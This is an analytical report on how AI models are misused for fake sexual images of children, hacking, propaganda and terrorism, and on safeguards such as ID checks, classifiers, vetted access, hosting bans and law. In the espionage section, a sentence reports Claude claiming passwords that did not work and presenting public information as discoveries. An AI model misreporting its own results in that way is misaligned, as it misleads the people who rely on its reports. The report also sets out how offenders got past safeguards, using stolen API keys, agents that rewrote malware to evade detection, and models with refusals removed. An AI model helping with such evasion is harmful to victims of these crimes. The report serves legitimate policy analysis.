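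Children in Britain can use a service called Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate more than doubled. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that these reports include images altered with ordinary editing software. Some of the increase may also be due to more children learning that the service exists.

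Surveys can also miscount cases, because children can't report images they have never seen and some may wrongly suspect that an image was made with AI. Still, the surveys and the requests to Report Remove don't depend on analysts searching the internet, and they suggest that the harm extends far beyond a few hidden forums.

### Was fine-tuning the cause?

People who had never fine-tuned a model probably harmed many of these victims. A "nudify" service is an app or website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The first well-known one was on sale in 2019, two years before the LoRA paper.

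In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of such apps, and 11 boys were involved in making or sharing the images. In Romania, a secondary-school student made fake nudes of 11 classmates. In South Korea in 2024, thousands of fakes circulated through networks on the messaging service Telegram, affecting more than 200 schools and universities as well as the armed forces. More than 80% of the people arrested there were teenagers.

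These cases are the best available evidence of how little skill an offender needs, but the evidence is indirect. A 15-year-old may be able to train a model, and the people police catch may be the least careful. The Internet Watch Foundation, which recounts all three cases, doesn't establish which tools the South Korean offenders used. But it would be surprising if all 11 boys in one Spanish case had learned to fine-tune a model, and an app made that unnecessary. In Thorn's research, the few young people who admitted making fake nudes described the tools as easy to get.

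The misuse of Grok is even stronger evidence that users don't need to train anything. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to undress people in photographs. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) traces the episode to a new feature for altering pictures. A user only had to find a photograph and type a request, and Grok posted the result publicly.

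*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, reached a higher estimate of 3 million by including men and children. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had generated over 11 days, and found that about 65% were sexualised.

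The estimate for children is less certain. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts it at 23,000, or 0.5% of all images. That is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could shift the estimate by about 20% in either direction, before allowing for mistakes in judging ages. "Sexualised" is a broad label that can include a picture of someone in a bikini, and a classifier can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented.

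Indicator reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found far fewer images, about 6,700 sexually suggestive ones from Grok on X in 24 hours. The count of 3 million in 11 days comes to about 270,000 a day. The two counts may cover different days and different parts of X. Even the lower count amounts to large-scale abuse, mostly by people who would have needed no technical skill.

The main routes to a fake image of a real person differ in who does the technical work and in who can stop it:

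| Route | Who did the technical work | What the user needed | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an adapter | The user | Pictures, a good computer and time to learn | Nobody, if the user kept it private |
| Downloading an adapter | Whoever uploaded it | A good computer | The hosting site, until others had copies |
| Nudify service | The operator | A photograph | The operator, or companies it relied on |
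| Grok | xAI, the company behind it | A photograph | xAI |

The most widespread kind of abuse therefore did not require fine-tuning. The school cases and the Grok episode would probably have happened even if nobody had invented LoRA. An operator may have fine-tuned the model behind a nudify service, but one person does that work and the customers never see it.

The case for blaming fine-tuning is much stronger for models of particular people, especially known victims of child abuse. General-purpose services mostly try to block such material, but people who run open-weight models at home can often avoid the filters easily. Four-fifths of "Celebrity" variants are tagged as adapters, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open image models add considerable risk of this kind. This doesn't prove it, since some of the same people might have found another method without open models.

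Offenders who most fear being caught also have a reason to avoid services such as Grok. The Internet Watch Foundation has seen warnings on hidden forums that companies running such services might keep records that identify users. Some forums ban people who use these services. These offenders prefer to run open-weight models on their own machines, so better monitoring by companies would do little to stop them, though it could deter the much larger number of casual offenders.

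Fine-tuning is becoming less important even for producing specific likenesses. The foundation's analysts report that some newer models can produce a convincing likeness from a single picture with no extra training. Counting adapters was a reasonable way to track the problem in 2024, but by 2026 their number could fall simply because people no longer need them.

### When someone else has done the work

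On the site that Hawkins and colleagues studied, "Celebrity" variants had about 5,300 downloads for every account that had uploaded one. Uploaders needed to know how to train an adapter, or at least how to follow a tutorial. Downloaders only needed to know how to run an image model, and customers of a nudify service didn't need to know even that.

So the average person's ability to fine-tune is a poor guide to how many people can misuse a fine-tuned model. As with text models altered not to refuse, it matters more whether someone with the skill will share such a model, and whether anyone can remove it before it spreads.

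Others can disrupt a website because it has to stay online and usually has to take payments. X restricted Grok's image feature on 14 January 2026, about two weeks after the flood of sexual images began, although Engadget says the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images. Nobody can restrict an adapter file that is already on thousands of private computers.

Running such a website still takes some technical skill, but AI agents may reduce how much is needed. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that agents could help offenders build and maintain sites and apps they couldn't manage alone. This is a prediction, but a plausible one given what coding agents already do for other users.

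Ready-made model files remove so much of the skill barrier here because the harmful product is the image. Once a file can generate convincing images, the user has little difficult work left, whereas someone using a model that gives good advice about biology would still have to do the laboratory work.

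## Observed misuse: cybercrime, propaganda and terrorism

A fake nude does harm as soon as other people see it, but hackers, propagandists and terrorists have more to do after a model has answered them. A hacker has to get into a network and make money from what is there, a propagandist has to find an audience, and a terrorist has to obtain materials. The important facts in each case are what the offender built and what people still had to do themselves.

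Most offenders in the public record used a ready-made model without changing it. A smaller group put one inside an agent framework that they had written or downloaded. A few ran open-weight models on their own machines, and well-documented cases of criminals fine-tuning a text model are very rare. This ranking partly reflects the source of the records, most of which come from AI companies reporting on their own customers.

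### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

The most detailed count comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, which is software for breaking into, damaging or spying on computers. Only 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in.

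Most of these people therefore wanted help with preparation. Writing malware on one's own computer is close to ordinary programming, while steering an attack through somebody else's network requires reacting to surprises and avoiding notice. Four-fifths of the accounts had used Claude Code, an agent anyone could subscribe to, so their users didn't have to build one.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the offender's profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. A high score doesn't mean an attack worked, because someone who wrote working malware but never used it could still get one.

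Offenders' skill was only weakly related to the risk they posed. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remaining score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in risk. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled offenders used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

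Anthropic's explanation is that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That is plausible, but skill is hard to judge when an AI is doing much of the work, and errors in judging it would also weaken the correlation. The 832 accounts are also not a random sample, because the study covers only banned accounts with enough detail to classify.

### Offenders who seemed to depend on AI

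Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a person in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and offered it on criminal forums in packages costing $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without help. The seller still had to run a hidden website, advertise and deal with buyers themselves. Anthropic considered the ransomware capable but reports no sales or victims, so the case is better evidence that an unskilled person could make such a product than that the product did much damage.

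Heavy use of AI doesn't prove a lack of skill. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who also relied on Claude to write malware but clearly understood how Windows works. Someone who saw only the finished code could not easily tell the two apart.

The evidence of dependence is stronger for North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote programming jobs at Western companies. The state used to train such workers for years. Anthropic found some who apparently could not write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet kept their jobs. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with doing those jobs. This misuse is hard to detect because nearly every request looks like one from an honest junior programmer.

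In another 2025 case, one criminal used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude did much of the break-in work, sorted the stolen files and used victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand.

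This criminal doesn't look like a novice. They gave the agent a file of standing instructions describing their preferred methods, and they worked on an operating system designed for security specialists. AI seems mainly to have let one competent person do the work of a team. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by an agent

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News (2025) reports that only some of the attempts succeeded. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation by itself.

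That percentage measures how much of the work the agent did, and the remaining 10–20% may have included the hardest parts. People chose the targets, stepped in at a few key moments and had to check what the agent told them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery.

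The group had also built the framework that made this possible, by connecting Claude Code to existing security software. Guru and colleagues gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. The campaign differed from those accounts because its framework let Claude go from one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for a person. Building that framework in 2025 took considerable skill.

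### The strongest cases of 2026

By 2026, offenders could download something similar. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and several of them ran on public agent frameworks or on versions adapted from them. The four clearest cases involved very different people:

| Offender | Apparent skill | Result | What people still did |
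|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Professional | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Chose targets and revised the agents' instructions |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Mixed | One took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company | Set goals and demanded payment |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Trained in computing | Targeted about 50 organisations and found unknown flaws in security software | Developed the system and took part in some break-ins |
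| A lone French-speaking activist | Unclear | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Chose political targets and published stolen data |

The Russian-speaking spies used AI agents to check whether security products could detect their malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain time by identifying a malicious program because the attacker needed people to rebuild it, but this group had automated much of that work.

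ShinyHunters affiliates often gave the agent a general goal, such as finding valuable data, without understanding the victim's systems themselves. One break-in went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Some affiliates carelessly exposed their own servers and passwords, which is one reason to doubt that they were all experts.

The activist, who Anthropic believes acted alone, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign platform, and then built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

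Anthropic sums up the trend as "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases better support a narrower claim, that attacks need fewer people. The spies were already professionals, ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before agents were capable, and one of the students had been an intern at a security company. The activist is the best candidate for an amateur whom AI turned into a serious attacker, but Anthropic doesn't establish what this person could have done without AI.

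The company defines uplift as the additional harm caused with AI beyond what would occur without it. But it has no comparison group, so its statements that such campaigns would until recently have needed whole teams are expert judgements. They fit RAND's finding that a coding agent could complete practice attacks that most people in its trial could not.

Anthropic notes, however, that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from it. It also reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the most automated attacks were not necessarily the most harmful.

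Some offenders also avoided paying for the model. The activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that connect a company's software to a model and bill the company for its use. A stolen key gives the thief access to a strong closed model and makes the activity look like the owner's. The thief gets past two parts of the barrier, money and permission, without any fine-tuning.

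### Criminal chatbots and what is inside them

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have advertised chatbots as custom models for crime. If accurate, the advertisements would be good evidence that criminals fine-tune text models. The best known of these chatbots was WormGPT, which the security company SlashNext drew attention to in July 2023. SlashNext reported that it ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021, and that its seller claimed to have trained it on material about malware. The seller withdrew it in August 2023.

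Other sellers then reused the name WormGPT. In 2025 Cato Networks, another security company, examined two products with that name. One passed its customers' requests to Grok, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Trend Micro had reported in 2024 that criminals were mostly selling ways to misuse commercial models and seldom trained their own.

Researchers test only the products they can get access to, so these findings can't support a reliable percentage. They do show that the number of criminal chatbots on sale is a bad measure of how many custom models exist, because a seller can put a new name on a commercial model in an afternoon and buyers have little way to check.

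Buyers may not even get the model they paid for. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers.

The provider of a resold commercial model can cut off every customer at once by closing the seller's account, but it can't do this to a chatbot that runs on the seller's own copy of an open-weight model. Since altered open-weight models are free to download, these sellers mostly offer convenience.

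### The Binance theft as a check on attribution

AI can be involved in an incident without having helped the attacker. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the attack followed months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

That tool belonged to Binance. *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) quotes Ori Segal, a security executive, who argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, the theft shows how dangerous it is to give AI tools access to valuable systems, but it is little evidence on whether attackers need less skill. The FBI had already blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange,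 Bybit, in February 2025, before AI agents could run much of an attack.

Segal is only one expert, and the attackers may have used AI in ways that left no trace. But a database that simply counted "AI-related" crimes would list this case as the largest. A case is evidence of a lower barrier only if AI is known to have done something for the offender that they would otherwise have had to learn, pay for or do without.

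### Propaganda: easy to write, hard to spread

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, is the clearest case of propagandists running their own models. Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, reported in 2025 that the network was using self-hosted versions of Meta's Llama 3 with their refusals removed. CopyCop had earlier relied on OpenAI's models. Other people had already altered and published such versions of Llama 3, so CopyCop's operators didn't need to know how to fine-tune a model.

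The operators probably lost little by switching, because rewriting a news story with a political slant doesn't take the strongest available model. The switch also gave them access that no American company could cut off. They still couldn't hide the results, because propaganda has to be public to have any effect.

Getting people to read propaganda is much harder than producing it. Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few of the operations OpenAI tracks get above 1 or 2. The main account of a Russian operation described in OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) had 172 followers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that the Chinese operations it examined had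 spread meaningfully beyond their own activity.

Anthropic's 2026 report covers nine operations, and most of their content also attracted little or no real interest. One of them, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake X accounts commented on the articles. Anthropic rated the operation 2. The agency changed its politics to suit whoever was paying, and Claude could rewrite the same story for opposing sides.

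In October 2026, however, OpenAI reported two operations that did reach people. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that tried to influence coverage of the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and had never before disrupted an operation with that rating.

The Russian campaign ran a supposed research centre. Its employees in Latin America apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they produced much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

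They also used it for some of the deception, including fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, they released a recording of a supposed water-company employee claiming the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz, which the government had to deny. OpenAI also found that the operators' internal reports claimed credit for events they hadn't caused, so those reports are poor evidence of success.

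The Iranian campaign allows a more direct comparison, because the same people used the same model in two ways. They used it to polish long articles, which they offered to editors under seven invented names, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them. They also used it to generate batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's ratings as 4 for the articles and 2 for the comments.

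So the audience came from access to real outlets. AI helped the Iranian operators get that access by giving them English good enough for an editor to accept. This reduced the skill they needed, but they still had to find willing editors and keep up their false identities. OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

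One of Anthropic's cases fits this too. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts for a radio station that already had listeners, to draft employment contracts and to score the staff's articles. Anthropic rated the case 4. Claude refused when the operator wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, but the operator carried on with anonymous sources.

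These ratings measure how far content spread, and it may have spread widely without changing anyone's mind. They may also understate what AI propaganda could achieve, because the companies stopped some operations before those operations had time to build an audience.

### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot found that models often fail to refuse requests for help with terrorism. The organization also keeps a tracker of real cases involving AI, which lists more than 30. This count shows that terrorists use these tools, but not how much the tools helped them.

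In January 2025, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people, and police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it. OpenAI said the model had given him information already available online, along with warnings. The FBI treated the case as a suicide, not terrorism, so whether it counts as terrorist misuse of AI depends on the definition of terrorism.

In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in what the FBI called an act of terrorism. Investigators found that he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. The program may have shortened his research, but it couldn't provide the material for the bomb, which prosecutors charged another man with supplying.

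Sceptics argue from cases like these that AI makes terrorists more efficient but doesn't transform what they can do. Terrorists could already write and translate propaganda and look things up, and AI makes these tasks faster and easier. As chatbots become as common as search engines, most terrorists will have used one. The number of cases involving AI would then rise even if AI contributed nothing.

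The reply is that efficiency can determine whether a small group or a lone attacker acts at all. AI saves some time for an organisation with translators and designers, but it now lets one person without them produce propaganda in languages they don't speak. A chatbot also answers follow-up questions in private, whereas asking another person might lead to an arrest. The known cases mostly involve chatbots from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about agents that can complete long tasks by themselves.

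This reply is fairly convincing about producing propaganda, though terrorists, like governments, have difficulty finding an audience for it. For attacks, the public cases still fit the sceptics' view better. Attackers faced obstacles besides missing information, and none of the cases described here required a custom model. A single attack in which a model clearly supplied the missing expertise would change that judgement, but more cases of attackers who had merely asked a chatbot something would not.

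### Whose cases get counted

How likely a case is to enter the record depends heavily on which kind of system the offender used:

| What the offender used | Examples | Who could see the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| A ready-made model or agent | The ransomware seller; the Iranian article writers | The provider |
| An agent framework around a ready-made model | The 2025 espionage campaign; the lone activist | The provider, though a stolen key could hide the user |
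| A self-hosted open-weight model | CopyCop | Nobody outside the operation |
| A model the offender fine-tuned | The first WormGPT, if its seller was honest; many image adapters | Nobody, if the offender ran it privately |

Most publicly documented misuse involves ready-made models, but these are also the easiest for companies to monitor. A model run at home leaves no log with a provider, so investigators learn about it only if they seize the computer or if the results reveal its use. The public record is therefore good evidence that unmodified models are enough for a great deal of misuse, but weak evidence that self-hosted and fine-tuned models are rarely misused.

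Even a provider sees only part of what its own users do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that offenders increasingly use several companies' models for the same operation, and its 2026 report of the same title adds that they typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts. A company may know that someone asked for malware but never learn whether they used it.

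An offender can also disappear from a company's records but continue its attacks. When a North Korean group that attacks software developers opened four accounts, Anthropic banned two before the group had sent any requests, and the group abandoned the other two. Anthropic reports that outside researchers have since linked the group's campaign to more than 140 victims.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 examples are notable and novel and "aren't typical misuse". A reader who treats them as typical will overestimate how capable the average offender is.

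AI companies and security firms can also gain from alarming stories. A report that criminals did remarkable things with a model advertises the model, and a security firm can sell protection against the threat it describes. The National (2026) quotes a critic on X who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's claims although nobody can verify them. But reports of misuse also embarrass the company whose product the criminals used, and a company that wanted only good publicity could choose not to publish them.

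Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of how the Russian-speaking spies had stolen data through hotel networks. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries, tipped Anthropic off about the radio operation and independently confirmed who was involved. This evidence shows that the operations took place, but outsiders can seldom check how much of the work the AI did, because only the AI company has the chat records.

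## Safeguards in operation: accounts, hosts, law and physical supplies

Anthropic and OpenAI caught the offenders they reported on partly because they keep records of what customers ask. A developer gets no such records when someone runs a downloaded copy of its model. Account checks affect only people who need an account, but a chemical supplier can turn away a suspicious buyer whatever model that buyer used.

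### Accounts, filters and bans

An ordinary account with an AI company requires little more than an email address, plus a payment card for heavy use. Companies ask for more when the customer wants something riskier. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks "for a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. An individual must show a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, screenshot or digital ID, and may have to take a live selfie. A business must give its legal name, address and registration number.

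An identity check takes an honest customer a few minutes. It probably deters many casual offenders, who don't want their names attached to their requests. It is much less effective against people who deceive for a living. North Korean workers have kept jobs at Western companies under false identities, and a group that can fool an employer for months can presumably fool a document check. The activist who broke into European political organisations avoided the check by using stolen API keys. An ID also doesn't show what a customer intends to do, so the soldier who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas could have shown his own.

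Once someone has an account, a misuse filter can block individual exchanges. The filter is usually a separate AI model, called a classifier, that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. There is little public evidence on how much filters slow people down. In RAND's hacking trial, participants who met refusals sometimes had to ask several more times. That adds only minutes, though someone acting on impulse may give up sooner than a trial participant.

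Monitoring is weak against one bad question and much stronger against a long campaign. Suppose a company has a chance *d* of noticing a misuser on any given day. The chance of going unnoticed for *n* days is then (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* were 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, 98% of misusers would go unnoticed for one day, 55% for 30 days and 13% for 100 days. A misuser can start again with a new account, which is the main reason to combine monitoring with identity checks.

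Investigators can also uncover a whole operation from one lead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed research institute, which had a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts. The campaign had reached only small audiences, so the ban may not have prevented much harm.

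A ban seriously hinders an offender only if they depend on that company's model. CopyCop moved from OpenAI's models to self-hosted ones and kept publishing, and the North Korean group that attacks software developers continued without its Claude accounts. Bans interrupt misuse on one service, but the number of bans doesn't measure how many offenders stopped.

### Vetted access to stronger abilities

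A filter that blocks attackers also hinders defenders, because looking for a flaw to fix it resembles looking for one to exploit. OpenAI therefore lets people it has checked use its models with fewer refusals. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards", and names 17 companies that had signed up, mostly banks, technology firms and security specialists.

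In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that the company planned to release the model broadly but keep its full hacking power for a limited group of testers.

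Applicants to the vetted programme, now called Daybreak, give OpenAI extra identification and explain the professional work they want to do. OpenAI also considers the risk and whether the applicant can help defenders more widely. Individuals need a government ID check and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is the one signing in. The extra security makes sense because an approved account is worth stealing. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gives 1 September 2026 as the deadline for the key, while OpenAI's help pages give existing members until 1 October. Anyone who misses the deadline drops back to ordinary access.

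Biology has a similar scheme. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access to a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for vetted developers and US government partners working on defences against disease.

Vetting shuts out most novices, who have no professional record to show. A skilled individual with a real job in security may well qualify, and an organised group could try to work through somebody who does. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". These documents explain the rules but don't report how many bad applicants OpenAI turned away or how many approved members it later caught misusing their access, so the case for vetting rests mostly on reasoning.

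Vetting also loses value as open-weight models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already good at exploiting software flaws, and anyone can download it without applying for access.

### Holding a model back

A closed developer can also keep a model from everyone until its safeguards are ready. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

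This is unusually good evidence about the state of misuse filters, because the admission delayed Anthropic's own product launches. The pause covers only new models, so misusers can keep using those already on sale. It also helps for only a limited time. If open-weight models stay about three months behind closed ones, a comparable model that nobody can filter could appear about three months after Anthropic would have released its own.

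Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". That is a fair description of closed models, but it is much less true of open-weight models because other people can remove most of the safeguards.

Closed developers can also withdraw a model after release. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of launching them, to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Honest customers lost the models too, and Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action. The episode shows that withdrawal works,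 but also that a government can order it on disputed grounds.

### Screening at fine-tuning services

Customers who fine-tune a closed model face these account checks as well as screening of their data and of the finished model. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that if screening fails, the provider can still detect the misuse and revoke access, which is impossible with public weights. However, the provider may not detect every attempt.

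The provider loses this second chance when its service works on open-weight models and lets the customer download the result, as Tinker does. Any screening then has to succeed before the download.

Novices benefit most from a fine-tuning service because it does the technical work they can't do themselves, so screening also affects them most. They also give the service a name, a payment record and a copy of their data. Someone with working code can avoid the service by renting a graphics card, which costs less than $5 for a small job. Coding agents can increasingly supply that code, so this difference between novices and skilled people is shrinking.

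### Sites that host models

A hosting site can affect thousands of people by removing one file. Hawkins and colleagues counted tens of thousands of models of celebrities on one such site, Civitai. For years, Civitai banned sexual images of real people but allowed models that could produce them.

Payment companies helped to change that. Civitai tightened its content rules in April 2025 under pressure from them, but its card processor still cut it off in May because it allowed explicit AI images. Within days, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing new laws and its payment partners. The pressure didn't depend on anyone proving a crime, so it worked faster than a prosecution would have. But payment companies can use the same power against lawful material, and their decisions get much less scrutiny than a court's.

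In July 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to another large host. Someone who could once type a celebrity's name into a search box now had to find out where the file had gone. That probably deters some casual users and delays determined ones by an evening. The ban has no effect on people who kept copies or who train their own adapters.

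Hosts are more lenient about text models that don't refuse requests. Thousands of these models are public, and they have legal uses, such as fiction and safety research. Developers can forbid misuse in a model's licence, but Özcan and colleagues point out that these terms are often hard to enforce. They cite Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

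Nudify services are easier to disrupt than model files because they depend on services from ordinary companies. In 2025, the publication Indicator examined 85 nudify sites and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivery, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. Any of those companies could have made the sites harder to run. The number still running suggests that the companies made little effort to do so, or that operators quickly found replacements.

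### Cloud and chip companies

A cloud company knows who pays for a graphics card but usually knows little about what the customer does with it. The fine-tuning that would undo O'Brien and colleagues' filtering takes about 10 hours on one card. In a data centre with 100,000 cards, that is one part in 240,000 of a day's capacity, and from outside, the card running the job looks like any other busy card. The company could inspect the customer's data, but businesses with trade secrets rent cards on the understanding that it won't.

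In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large AI models. The department had not finalised the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind it. Even if finalised, the rule would have missed small fine-tuning jobs by both Americans and foreigners. Export controls on advanced chips also miss these jobs, because they can slow a company that needs thousands of chips but not a person fine-tuning a small model on one gaming card.

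Checks by cloud companies could matter more for the largest models. Running Kimi K3 takes about eighteen data-centre cards, which hardly any individual owns. A business offering an altered copy to the public would have a hosting provider, bills and customers, so authorities could put pressure on it, at least in a country willing to act. These checks become less useful as small models improve.

### What the law covers

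A person who fine-tunes a model at home is subject to laws against abusive images but almost never to laws on frontier AI, which apply to companies that use enormous amounts of computing power.

British law already prohibited AI-generated sexual images of children, but it did not cover someone who had only a tool for making them. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would create an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Because the offence includes adapting, it would cover a person who turns a general model into an abusive one. The bill was still in the House of Lords in early 2026, and the offence will have no effect until it comes into force. A separate offence of creating a sexual image of an adult without consent took effect in England and Wales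 in February 2026.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not mention training an adapter, and an adapter file is not itself an image. The law therefore helps a victim once an image is online but can't prevent someone from making it.

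The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce them in August 2026. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, the number of weights cancels out, and only the number of tokens, *D*, matters:

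D(fine-tuning) > D(pretraining) ÷ 3

Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, so its threshold is 5 trillion. That is about 16,000 times the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. The rule is suited to deciding who has to document and test a major new model, but it was never likely to catch someone fine-tuning a model for misuse on a rented graphics card.

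Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers an ordinary person who fine-tunes a downloaded model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but developers must have used that much computing themselves. Training a 70-billion-weight model on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ calculations, roughly 1/780,000 of the threshold. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, uses similar thresholds.

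These laws can still affect the model that person starts with, because they make large developers assess a model's risks before publishing it. But several of the best open-weight models come from China, where regulators in California and New York have little influence.

Toh and Jain propose regulating users as well as developers. Their plan sorts AI systems into three tiers by ability, autonomy, area of use and demonstrated safety, and places each system in the strictest tier that any of these criteria requires. Anyone could download systems in the lowest tier, but only identified and vetted users could access those in the highest, through a provider that keeps records. This would close the gap that the compute thresholds leave, but only if developers everywhere stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models.

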